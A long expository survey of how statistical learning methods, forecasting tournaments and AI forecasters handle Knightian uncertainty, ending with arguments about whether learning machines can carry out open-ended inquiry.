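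A method's past success is not enough to show that it will work on the next problem. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that choosing a method by its record is itself learning from examples, so the same counting argument applies. However many problems a method has solved, every possible next problem is still compatible with them. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) similarly argues that the success of machine learning may be evidence that the world is simple, but that this evidence does not explain the success. Keynes had similar trouble finding grounds to believe in limited variety.

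Sterkenburg and Grünwald offer only a conditional justification. The learner supplies data and a set of candidate rules, and the theory shows that a standard method will do nearly as well as the best rule in the set. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) likewise concludes that no set has an absolute justification. A hospital has good medical reasons to include rules about blood pressure and age, but Knight's manufacturer, deciding whether to extend a factory, has much less basis for choosing a set.

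### Following the best adviser

Online learning needs no assumption about the source of the data because its guarantee is more modest. Suppose that in each of 10,000 rounds a learner follows one of 100 advisers, then finds out the loss, from 0 to 1, that each adviser's suggestion would have caused. The learner aims for a total loss only slightly larger than that of the best single adviser. Researchers call the difference between these totals regret.

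The learner starts by giving every adviser a weight of 1. In each round it follows one adviser, chosen at random in proportion to the weights, and then multiplies each adviser's weight by e^(−η × loss). With η set at 0.0607, an adviser that was completely wrong loses about 6% of its weight. An adviser whose total loss is 100 more than the best adviser's has only 0.2% of the best adviser's weight, so the learner rarely follows it.

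The total weight starts at 100. At the end it is at least e^(−ηL*), where L* is the best adviser's total loss, since that adviser's weight is part of it. Another inequality of Hoeffding's shows that each round multiplies the total weight by at most e^(−η × learner's expected loss + η²/8). Combining the two gives

regret ≤ (ln 100) / η + 10,000η / 8 ≈ 76 + 76 = 152.

In general the limit is √((T/2) ln N) for N advisers and T rounds. It holds whether or not the rounds follow a pattern. The learner uses only the losses, so it doesn't need a list of possible outcomes, and an outcome nobody imagined does no special harm if its loss stays on the scale.

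Raginsky and Nedić (2013), in *Online Discrete Optimization in Social Networks in the Presence of Knightian Uncertainty*, present this kind of learning as a response to Knightian uncertainty. In their example, someone makes the same journey every day while traffic on each road changes arbitrarily, and learns to do almost as well as they would by always taking the best fixed route.

The guarantee limits the learner's loss only relative to that of the best adviser. If the best of the 100 loses 6,000 over the 10,000 rounds, the learner may lose about 6,152. The limit also depends on the largest loss possible in a single round. If one round could cost a company 10,000 times as much as an ordinary bad round, the limit on the extra loss becomes about 1.5 million ordinary losses, and the company could go bankrupt long before the learner had reduced the weight of the adviser responsible. For a single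 round the limit is about 1.5, which is useless because nobody can lose more than 1. Online learning therefore gives no useful guarantee to someone facing a single event such as a European war.

Raginsky and Nedić also assume that the learner's actions do not affect later costs. If competitors react to what a company does, later costs would have been different if the company had always followed the best adviser, so a small regret no longer shows that the company did well.

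### A prior over every program

Someone has to choose an online learner's advisers. In 1964 the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to include every predictor that a computer can run. In his scheme, coin tosses supply a program, one bit at a time, to a computer that can run any program. Solomonoff's probability for a sequence is the chance that the computer produces it. A program of k bits comes up with probability 2^(−k), so short programs count for more. The set of all programs comes close to the complete list of hypotheses that the engineer with the faulty pump lacked.

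Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, explains why such a mixture predicts well. Here a predictor's loss in each round is −log₂ of the probability it gave to what happened, so a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of one bit. If a predictor starts with weight w in the mixture, the mixture gives any sequence at least w times the probability that the predictor gives it, so the mixture's total loss is at most −log₂ w bits higher than the predictor's. For a predictor with a weight of 2^(−300), the difference is at most 300 bits, however many rounds there are. The mixture can also predict well when the source changes halfway through, because some programs describe a source that changes.

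Nobody can carry out this calculation. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the reason in 1963, in a criticism of Carnap. For any predictor that a computer can run, a computer can also produce a sequence that the predictor never learns. It runs the predictor and always chooses a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2. No computable predictor can therefore learn every computable sequence. Putnam's sequence is an extreme case of a prediction that changes what it predicts, like the road that becomes jammed because the radio reported it clear.

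Approximating Solomonoff's probabilities doesn't avoid this problem. Sterkenburg notes that anyone who approximates them must decide when to stop and make a prediction. If a computer can follow the stopping rule, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it.

The choice of computer matters too. A program that takes 300 bits on one machine may take a million on another, and Sterkenburg observes that two machines can assign the same sequence probabilities that differ by an arbitrarily large factor. Ebtekar and colleagues propose choosing a machine with access to everything the predictor already knows. On a computer with internet access, for instance, a short command can produce the text of *Hamlet*. They prove that another predictor can then beat Solomonoff's only to the extent that its code contains extra information about the data. This choice is sensible, but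 it makes the prior depend on what people knew beforehand. Sterkenburg also doubts that the preference for short programs explains the method's success, since the proof of that success requires only that every predictor have some weight.

### Ranges from past errors

Conformal prediction, developed by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues, turns any model's predictions into ranges that contain the true value at a known rate. Suppose a hospital has a model that predicts how many days a patient will stay. The hospital applies the model to 99 past patients whose data were not used to build it and ranks the errors by size. If the 90th smallest error is four days and the model predicts a ten-day stay for a new patient, the hospital gives a range of six to fourteen days.

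If the 99 past patients and the new one are exchangeable in de Finetti's sense, meaning that their order does not matter, that range has at least a 90% chance of containing the true figure. The new patient's error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This holds even if the model is bad, though the ranges will then be wide. Delseny and colleagues recommend the method partly because it needs no retraining.

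Exchangeability is slightly weaker than Hoeffding's assumption that cases are independent and come from one source, but distribution shift violates it too. If a fifth of new patients have an unfamiliar disease and all of their stays fall outside the ranges, the success rate drops to 0.8 × 90% = 72%. The 90% is also an average, so if a fifth of patients are 70 or older, the ranges could be right for every younger patient and only half of the older ones. The method needs at least nine past cases to give a 90% range, so it cannot give one for an event with no precedents.

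### Guarding against a set of sources

Other researchers replace a single prediction with a set of probabilities, often called a credal set. In *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics*, Chau, Caprio and Muandet (2025) describe a growing field of machine learning that does this. They treat Knightian uncertainty and "unknown unknowns" as names for epistemic uncertainty, although sets of probabilities deal only with ambiguity.

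In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) make the set wider where evidence is scarce. For each new case, their method looks for similar training cases, counts the closest ones most heavily, and estimates the chance of each outcome from them. It then keeps every probability that explains those cases at least a certain fraction as well as the estimate does. Suppose that the estimated chance of intensive care is 10%, e is the amount of evidence, and the fraction is 15%. The method keeps every p for which

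(p / 0.1)^(0.1e) × ((1 − p) / 0.9)^(0.9e) ≥ 0.15.

| Evidence, in equivalent similar patients | Range for the chance of intensive care |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8% to 12% |
| 100 | 5% to 17% |
| 5 | 0.1% to 51% |

The estimate is 10% in every row, but the width of the range depends on what Keynes called the weight of evidence. Löhr and colleagues then apply the worst-case rule inside the range, with extra attention to the largest losses. In their experiments, which included shifted data, this avoided catastrophic decisions with little loss of average performance.

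The range widens only if new patients look different from past ones. Patients with a new disease that has the symptoms of flu would resemble thousands of old flu cases, so the range would be narrow and possibly wrong. The method also assumes that the training cases came independently from one source.

Vanessa Kosoy helped develop infra-Bayesianism, a theory that starts from the fact that a learner cannot hold an exact model of a world containing other learners as complex as itself. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes the problem with two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to a certain class. A strategy that does well against everything in the class may lie outside it, so at least one of them may face a strategy they had assumed was impossible.

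The solution is to use hypotheses that describe only part of the world. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, give the example of a household robot that can predict its own movements and the behaviour of objects quite precisely, but can only give a set of probabilities for what people will do. Nature may choose anything within the set, in reaction to the robot if necessary. For a learner in this position,

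regret = T × V − expected total reward,

where V is the highest average reward that someone who knew the true hypothesis could guarantee in each of T rounds.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small working version in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. In one test, the learner chooses between two levers. In each round, lever 1 pays a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and lever 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The learner always pulls lever 2, which guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.4 per round, or 400 over 1,000 rounds. It therefore has no regret by Appel and Kosoy's definition, even if lever 1 would have paid 700. It never switches to lever 1, however well that lever seems to do, because the unknown process that sets the probabilities could change them at any time.

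Another test shows the downside of this caution. One lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the learner does not know which is which. In a "risky" world, the better lever also occasionally causes a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian learner assigns ordinary probabilities to which lever is better, but assumes the worst about whether the world is risky. Aryal and colleagues compared it with Bayesian learners that start with a probability that the world is risky, and measured regret relative to someone who knew everything about the world.

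| Share of worlds that are risky | Learner | Median regret |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, starting at 99% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, starting at 1% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, starting at 1% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian learner matched a Bayesian with the right starting probability and did far better than one with the wrong probability, but it did much worse when nearly every world was safe. Whether the protection is worthwhile depends on how often worlds are risky, which the learner did not estimate.

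Infra-Bayesian learners can also choose a whole policy when others react to it. In a third test, one box always holds $1, and another holds $10 only if a predictor expected the learner to leave the $1 behind. If the predictor is right with probability a, leaving the $1 yields 10a dollars on average, and taking both boxes yields 11 − 10a. The learner correctly left the $1 whenever a was above 0.55, but it knew the payments and the predictor's accuracy in advance.

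The theory's guarantees have two main limits. At least one hypothesis must be true of the world, though it may leave much unspecified, and the calculations can be too hard to carry out. Kosoy and Pathak found a special case, with simple linear relationships, in which a fast algorithm keeps regret growing roughly as √T. They proved that several slightly more general cases are NP-hard, so computer scientists expect no fast algorithm to exist for them.

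### What each method takes for granted

| Method | What it does without | What it still assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Testing on fresh cases | Knowledge of the source or of how the model works | Later cases come independently from the same source |
| Conformal prediction | Independent cases | Past and new cases are exchangeable |
| Online learning | Any assumption about the source | Many rounds, limited losses and at least one good adviser |
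| Solomonoff's prior | An unchanging source and a hand-picked set of hypotheses | A computable source and impossible computing power |
| Credal sets from local evidence | One exact probability for each case | Training cases from one source, a sound measure of similarity and a full list of outcomes |
| Infra-Bayesian learning | A complete model of the world | The truth lies within one of the sets, and the learner can do the calculations |

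A hospital with thousands of patients a year can check several of these assumptions while using the model. If the model's error rate climbs from 10% to 20%, the hospital's staff will notice within months and can collect new cases. Knight's manufacturer extends a factory once or twice in a working life, and so cannot discover a wrong assumption this way before spending the money.

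## Numerical forecasts of one-off events

Someone who gives probabilities for a hundred elections, treaties and company reports in a year can learn a good deal about their own judgement, although no two of those events are alike. In a forecasting tournament, organisers collect such probabilities from many people and score them once the results are known. Keynes wrote in 1937 that wars and the obsolescence of new inventions had no calculable probability. Tournament scores show whether people's probabilities for one-off events are better than guesses, though not whether anyone calculated them properly.

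The American psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting numerical forecasts of one-off events in the 1980s. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, writes that Tetlock did so because respected analysts disagreed so deeply about the cold war that it was hard to say what made them experts. Over nearly two decades, Tetlock gathered tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 experts. In his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, he reported that the experts on average barely beat chance and did worse than simple rules such as assuming that recent trends would continue.

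### Scoring a probability

Most tournaments use a score that the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Someone who always forecasts 0.5 scores 0.25 on every question.

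Forecasters do best under this rule by reporting what they believe. If you think an event has a 70% chance, you expect a forecast of 0.7 to score

(0.7 × 0.09) + (0.3 × 0.49) = 0.21

on average. Saying 1 to look confident would score 0.30, and saying 0.5 to look cautious would score 0.25.

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as their numbers imply, so that about 70% of the events they put at 70% happen. Calibration is only part of accuracy.

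| Forecaster | What they do | Calibrated? | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Says 50% every time | Yes | 0.25 |
| Ben | Picks out 500 likely events and is right about 90% of them, says 90% for those and 10% for the rest | Yes | 0.09 |
| Cara | Picks the same events as Ben, but says 100% and 0% | No | 0.10 |

Ann is perfectly calibrated but tells us nothing about any event. Cara is overconfident but far more useful, because she can tell likely events from unlikely ones.

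### Calibration without knowledge

In 1998 the economists Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster with no knowledge of the subject can be calibrated in the long run, whatever happens. Suppose an opponent controls the weather and knows the forecaster's method. If the method is a fixed rule, the opponent can make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise, much as Putnam's sequence defeats any computable predictor. The forecaster can avoid this by choosing forecasts partly at random, so that the opponent knows the method and the past record but not today's forecast.

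Say the forecaster uses only 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, and keeps a tally for each. On the days when they said 40%, it has rained three times more than 40% would imply. On the days when they said 50%, it has rained once less than it should have. Today they say 40% with probability 1/4 and 50% with probability 3/4. Count a step away from balance as positive and a step towards it as negative, and weight each step by the size of the existing error:

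if it rains, (1/4 × 3 × 0.6) − (3/4 × 1 × 0.5) = 0.075

if it stays dry, −(1/4 × 3 × 0.4) + (3/4 × 1 × 0.5) = 0.075.

The expected damage is the same small amount either way, so the opponent gains nothing by choosing. If some number has no error, the forecaster uses that one. Otherwise, a pair of neighbouring numbers like these always exists, because it can't rain too rarely on days with a forecast of 0% or too often on days with a forecast of 100%. With a finer scale and enough days, the errors become an arbitrarily small share of the forecasts.

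A record of good calibration is weak evidence that a forecaster understands wars or elections. A low Brier score is much better evidence, because no method guarantees one. If fair coin tosses decide the outcomes, for example, no forecaster can expect a score below 0.25.

A Brier score should be compared with a sensible baseline. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describe a tournament that the forecasting website ran in early 2026, in which 67% of the yes-or-no questions had the answer no. A person who gave yes a 33% chance on every question, without reading any of them, would have been calibrated and would have scored 0.22.

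### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started a forecasting tournament among five university-based teams. Over four years it asked nearly 500 questions about world affairs, most of which closed between a month and a year later. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led one team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers online. Volunteers could revise their forecasts as often as they liked until a question closed.

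The project's organisers also ran an experiment. They assigned volunteers to work alone or in teams, and gave some of them about an hour's training in probability, including how to start from the frequency of similar past events. Mellers, Tetlock and their colleagues reported in 2014 that training and teamwork each improved accuracy. Because both were assigned at random, the improvement can't be due to better forecasters having chosen them.

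Each year the organisers put the best 2% of forecasters, whom they called superforecasters, together in elite teams. In the first year this group averaged about 0.125 on the scale used here, against about 0.185 for everyone else. That gap overstates their skill, because the organisers picked them for their low scores and some had been lucky. Their results in later years are a fairer test. *Superforecasting* (2015), by Tetlock and Dan Gardner, reports that about 70% of superforecasters stayed in the top 2% from one year to the next, compared with the roughly 2% expected if scores were pure luck.

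The project also merged its forecasts for each question into one. It gave more weight to people with good records, then pushed the average away from 50%. If ten people each arrive at 70% from different evidence, their combined evidence should usually make us more than 70% sure. The merged forecasts beat the tournament's control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, after which IARPA dropped the other university teams.

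### Several years ahead

Forecasts become less accurate as the horizon grows. In Tetlock's early study, experts' forecasts came close to chance about five years out. Superforecasters later did better 300 days ahead than ordinary volunteers did 100 days ahead, but both horizons are under a year.

The most direct evidence on longer periods is a 2023 study by Tetlock and three colleagues. They scored estimates from 1988 and 1997 of which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change over 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. The researchers deliberately chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, so the result on nuclear weapons probably makes long-range forecasting in general look better than it is.

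Progress in AI has been much harder to forecast. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, asked 89 superforecasters and 80 experts 172 questions, many about the distant future. One was whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems did so, but superforecasters had given this a probability of 2.3% and AI experts 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). Those forecasts have Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked predictions against 18 months of later progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that in the summer of 2026 top forecasters put the chance of AI solving one of the Millennium Problems that year at 5%,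 and counts this among the forecasts that underestimated the speed of AI progress.

An event given a 5% probability can still happen, so a miss on one question wouldn't matter much. But these misses are all in the same direction and probably share a cause. Someone who expects AI to advance slowly will give low probabilities on dozens of questions, and those forecasts will fail together if it advances quickly. A tournament with 172 questions may therefore contain far fewer than 172 independent tests.

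### AI forecasters and skilled humans

AI forecasters are usually language models run by a program that searches the news, asks the model for a probability several times and combines the answers. Testing them on past events can give misleading results, because the model may have seen the answers in its training data or in a search. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of Metaculus' own research, cites this problem as a reason to doubt several claims that AI forecasters match top humans. Live tournaments avoid it by using questions about events that haven't happened yet.

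Metaculus has run six comparisons between its best bots and a team of ten professional forecasters, or Pros, chosen for their records. In the spring of 2026 both groups answered 99 of the same questions. The Pros had three days for each, could see one another's forecasts and could discuss them. The bots answered in the last hour and a half and could not see the Pros' numbers. Metaculus scores each question by

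100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / Pros' probability for it),

so a negative figure means that the bots did worse. The last column translates the average into a typical case.

| Season | Bot team's average score | If the Pros gave 60% to what happened, the bots gave |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 53.6% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 54.9% |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 50.3% |
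| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | 49.1% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 59.8% |

The summer figures come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December. A gap that small could easily be due to chance. With about 100 questions a season, the comparison is also fairly imprecise. The spring result is compatible with a bot team nearly five points behind the Pros or more than two points ahead. Individual Pros still took the top four places in the summer ranking, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so the result holds only for the best bots.

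The other main test is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Half its questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and computers generate the other half from sources such as economic and financial databases. In October 2025 the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters, and projected that the two would be equal in late 2026.

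AI systems matched superforecasters slightly earlier than expected. ForecastBench now uses an index on which, according to the research group Epoch AI, 100 is perfect and 50 is an uninformed guess. Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range* reports that in July 2026 superforecasters scored 69.3 and the company's own model ranked fourth with 67.7, equivalent to Brier scores of about 0.094 and 0.104. The same month, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One of them, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first to rank above superforecasters on market questions.

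Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock's project and sells forecasts, disputes this. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and AI systems answer different ones now, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment. In its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, some superforecasters add that frequent entries give AI systems many chances to score well by luck. Both points are fair, and the institute accepts the first. But the Metaculus Pros answered the same questions as the bots in the same weeks, and that comparison also ended in a near tie.

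Another weakness of the market questions is that forecasters see the current market price before they answer. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that none of the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested by August 2026 had clearly beaten the price, although Cassi and the superforecasters came close. Similarly, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, had four leading models forecast all 104 matches, and none had a better Brier score than the betting market. A forecaster who knows nothing about the event can do very well on such questions by copying the price, as Keynes's investors copied one another.

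On questions that close within weeks or months, the best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. In August 2026, AI agents held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting competition (de Neufville, *Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company.

### Questions without an answer

Forecasting tournaments do not test Knight's and Keynes's claims about when a person should decline to give a number, because every entrant has to submit one. Metaculus annulled 30 of its 327 questions in the spring of 2026, and a bot that had spotted a defective question in advance would have earned nothing for it.

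There is little direct evidence on whether models recognise questions that nobody can answer. Bogdan (2026), in *Free Energy Heuristics*, tested seven models on what he called Knightian questions, which included forecasts of events that do not recur and dilemmas such as which of two similar patients should get the only ventilator. Making the models reason longer lowered their accuracy on these questions by about 17 percentage points, but caused no such loss on matched questions with definite answers. The fall was clear in the larger open models and less certain in the two most advanced ones. This suggests that more reasoning can make answers worse when the evidence is poor. But the models still answered, so their lower scores do not show that they recognised the questions had no good answer.

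In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their probability of completing programming tasks before trying them. Every model was overconfident, though most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance. In another test, models could accept or refuse contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The tasks were chosen so that each model would succeed at half. After failures, some models learned to refuse more often, while others kept accepting nearly all the contracts. The models' choices were reasonable given their estimates, but the estimates were too high. These models are about a year old. Programming tasks have checkable answers, so a model that misjudges its ability to do them could do worse on a question about a war in twenty years.

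### Knight and Keynes after the tournaments

The results count against the strong reading of Keynes, that numerical forecasts of such events are worthless. One of the spring questions was whether Anthropic, an AI company, would be a designated supply chain risk on 1 May 2026. There is no set of similar companies from which to calculate a frequency. Yet across hundreds of questions like this, good forecasters reliably outscore both the general public and anyone who gives the same probability every time.

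Forecasters' success with one-off events fits Knight's view better than it first appears. He thought that we can group a person's judgements even when the events have nothing in common, and a forecaster's record is such a group. If a forecaster has a low Brier score and their 70% forecasts come true 70% of the time, an observed frequency supports their next 70% forecast. That frequency describes the forecaster's judgements, and the event may still have no reference class of its own.

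Good forecasters also group cases more loosely than Knight expected. In a survey described in *AI forecasting in 2026*, 40% of the makers of the top 15 bots said they calculated rigorous base rates, meaning frequencies in similar past cases, compared with 7% of those in the lower half of the prize winners. The evidence suggests that a manufacturer should at least start from a crude figure such as 60%, though Knight doubted that manufacturers would act on such figures. Metaculus also tells its own bots to put extra weight on the status quo, a convention that Keynes described and that works well over a few months.

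Forecasting tournaments may remove some of Knight's uncertainty, because a scored record measures the worth of a forecaster's judgement. Knight held that true profit exists only where people cannot measure that worth or pool enough judgements to even out the errors. Alexander notes that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, while an AI forecaster will answer at once. If a firm's competitors can buy good judgement about next quarter's prices as easily as it can, the firm will make no lasting profit from that judgement.

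Tournaments can score forecasts only on questions written to have a clear answer within months. The spring tournament asked for the average price of petrol in April 2026, whereas Keynes asked about the price of copper twenty years ahead. The organisers also supply the list of outcomes. A question about how many aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month allowed every number from 0 to 150 and a last answer for anything higher, so the list covered every possible result. A company launching a new product has to think of the possibilities itself, which a tournament does not test. When the list or the wording fails, the organisers annul the question, so the scores do not reflect the failure.

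The manufacturer also needs a conditional forecast of how much the factory will earn if the firm extends it, compared with what it would earn otherwise. Only one of the two will happen, so nobody can score the comparison. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago. The institute now studies the problem with a computer strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what would have happened, which a manufacturer cannot do with the market.

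### Rare disasters and average scores

The essayist and former options trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb has a deeper objection. He argues that in many fields a few extreme events cause most of the harm, so a person can have an excellent average score and still be ruined. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance each year. A forecaster who says 1% will average a Brier score of 0.0099, and one who says 0% will average 0.0100. The scores are nearly the same, but the second forecaster would spend nothing on precautions. The logarithmic score that Metaculus uses is more sensitive. If the disaster happened, a forecaster who had said 0.1% would score 230 points less than one who had said 1%. If it didn't happen, their scores would be almost the same.

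Taleb also distinguishes yes-or-no forecasts from what people stand to lose. Suppose two forecasters each give a 10% chance that an outbreak will kill more than 10,000 people. Both think that, if it does, the probability of more than D deaths is (10,000 / D)^a, but one puts a at 1.5 and the other at 1.1. The average toll of such an outbreak is then

10,000 × a / (a − 1),

which is 30,000 for the first and 110,000 for the second. They always get the same score on the question, yet a health ministry should prepare very differently depending on which of them is right, and ten past outbreaks would be too few to decide reliably between them. The World Cup bets show a mild version of this gap between forecasts and results. The four models picked the same likeliest result in 92% of matches, but their returns from betting ranged from a loss of 18% to a gain of 10%.

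Tetlock accepted much of this in a paper he wrote with Taleb in 2013. When Taleb and two colleagues later criticised the tournaments, Tetlock, Yunzi Lu and Mellers replied that the Good Judgment Project had aimed to help intelligence analysts make better probability judgements, which required questions with quick answers, and had never claimed to measure the risk of extreme events. They also argued that Taleb's own advice, that societies should guard against disasters even if that means many false alarms, depends on judgements of probability, because nobody can guard against everything and choosing which disasters to prepare for involves judging how likely they are. They admitted that it was unclear how far their training could improve judgements about rare, extreme events.

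That reply is right about choice, since a government that buys vaccines before asteroid defences has compared the two, even if it never wrote down a number. But it does not show that forecasters with a good record on quarterly questions can be trusted to estimate the chance of a rare disaster. If a disaster has a 1% chance each year, there is a 37% chance that a century will pass without one. If the annual chance is 0.1%, that rises to 90%. A hundred years of scores might therefore not show which estimate was more accurate.

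## Whether learning machines can carry out open-ended inquiry

Everyone who enters a forecasting tournament receives a list of questions and a date on which somebody will check the answers. Scientists and entrepreneurs often have neither, because part of their work is to find a question worth asking. Several groups of researchers argue that systems that rely on statistical learning cannot do this kind of work. The argument has three premises:

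1. Learned systems capture regularities in past data.
2. Open-ended inquiry needs questions and concepts that those data do not contain.
3. Nothing in such systems supplies them.

If all three claims are true, a learning machine may forecast petrol prices as well as anyone, but it will never arrive at an idea that people have not already had. Defenders of this conclusion agree that a machine cannot get beyond past data, but they give different reasons.

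### Closed worlds and unfamiliar mushrooms

Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, trace the problem to the mathematics that engineers start from. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives rewards and gradually settles on a policy, or rule for acting, that earns the highest expected reward. The standard model assumes that the policy will be used in a world that works like the one it was trained in. Engineers can vary the training world, but only in ways they have thought of, so other possibilities have no effect on the policy.

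Lehman and colleagues imagine a policy that decides which mushrooms to eat based on the size and thickness of the cap. It then encounters a new species whose measurements resemble those of edible ones. A neural network will probably treat the mushroom as food, while a sensible forager will leave it alone.

Ordinary expected value can justify the forager's caution. Suppose a meal is worth $10, a fatal one costs $1 million, and there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of poison. Eating the mushroom is then worth

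(0.999 × $10) − (0.001 × $1,000,000) ≈ −$990.

After training on thousands of harmless mushrooms with similar measurements, a network may estimate the chance that a mushroom is harmful at far below one in a thousand, and nothing in its training raises that estimate when the species is new.

Evolution handles novelty differently. Each organism amounts to a bet on how to survive, and its descendants make slightly different bets. Organisms also change one another's surroundings, so their descendants keep facing situations that no ancestor faced, and the losing bets disappear. Lehman and colleagues call this strategy "diversify-and-filter" and the engineers' strategy "anticipate-and-train". Their example is the zebra mussel, which reached the North American Great Lakes from Europe in ships' ballast tanks in the late 1980s and spread so fast that it clogged water pipes. By contrast, they thought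 it exceedingly ambitious to train a self-driving car only on American roads and expect it to cope with British ones.

The mussel is a favourable example, because hardly anyone notices the species that arrive somewhere new and die. Evolution also has no theories or foresight, yet it produced photosynthesis and the human brain. If blind variation and selection can do that, new designs can come from a process that a computer could imitate. Lehman and colleagues accept this and conclude that nothing prevents machine learning from using the same strategy. Their argument therefore supports premise 3 only for systems that train once on a fixed set of problems. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) similarly distinguishes optimisation, which suits a well-defined objective, from a search for novelty, which can generate new objectives.

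Some researchers have changed the mathematics instead. Aryal and colleagues did this with their infra-Bayesian learner, but its designers still have to supply the set of possible worlds.

### The Wright brothers' wind tunnel

In *Theory Is All You Need*, Felin and Holweg (2024) compare how people and machines learn language. By early 2024 the largest language models had trained on about 13 trillion words or parts of words, which would take a person 164,000 years to read day and night. A child hears about 36.5 million words in its first five years and learns to speak. Felin and Holweg take this as a sign that people learn by a different process. They argue that people form theories about causes, and that a theory can go against most of the available data, a mismatch they call "data-belief asymmetry". People who act on such a theory run experiments that produce data that nobody had before.

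Their main example is heavier-than-air flight. In 1901 the Wright brothers found that their glider produced much less lift than they had expected from published figures. They built a small wind tunnel, measured about 200 wing shapes, and used the results to design their next glider. In December 1903 they flew a powered aeroplane. A language model trained on everything in print in 1901 would have learned the misleading figures, along with the opinion of eminent scientists that such machines had little future.

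This case supports premise 2 well, since the brothers needed data that did not exist. It gives weaker support to the claim that machines cannot supply what is missing. The brothers got their data by measuring lift, and a computer that controlled a wind tunnel could do the same. People had also known for centuries what success would look like, so the question and the test were fixed before the brothers began. The comparison with the child shows that people need far less data than language models do, but not that a learner with a great deal of data can only imitate.

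### Markets and games that change

In *Are the Futures Computable?*, Townsend, Hunt and colleagues (2025) divide the Knightian uncertainty that entrepreneurs face into four connected problems: people's ignorance, indeterminism in practice, the new things that people create, and competitors who keep reacting to one another. They argue that computational irreducibility limits what AI can do here. A process is computationally irreducible if there is no faster way to learn its result than to go through every step. If a market is like this, no system can work out which product will win before the competitors have made their moves.

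Shackle had a similar worry about product launches, which is a good reason to distrust a sales forecast for something entirely new. But the same limit applies to anyone's forecast, including the entrepreneur's. People deal with it by selling a small batch and watching what happens, and a machine that can place orders and read sales figures can do that too.

*Artificial intelligence forces us to rethink Knightian uncertainty* (Ramoglou, Schaefer and colleagues, 2024), a commentary on that article, proposes revising the concept in light of AI. There is a case for this, because whether anyone has a well-founded probability depends partly on the tools available. A firm that can buy estimates from a forecaster with a long record of scored predictions has some probabilities that Knight's manufacturer lacked. Such estimates do not help with a product that nobody has yet imagined.

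In *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds*, Samothrakis, Soemers and Machlanski (2024) proposed testing machines with games of Knightian uncertainty, in which the rules, the rewards and the available moves and observations can all change abruptly at any point. For example, the rook in a chess game might start to move like a bishop, or a backgammon player might have to switch to checkers with the pieces left on the board.

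They suggest two levels of difficulty. At the first, an agent that has learned standard chess plays variants, such as one with a random starting position. At the second, it must play poker or backgammon after seeing only five to ten demonstration games. It gets no simulator of the new game, so it cannot search through possible moves as a chess program does.

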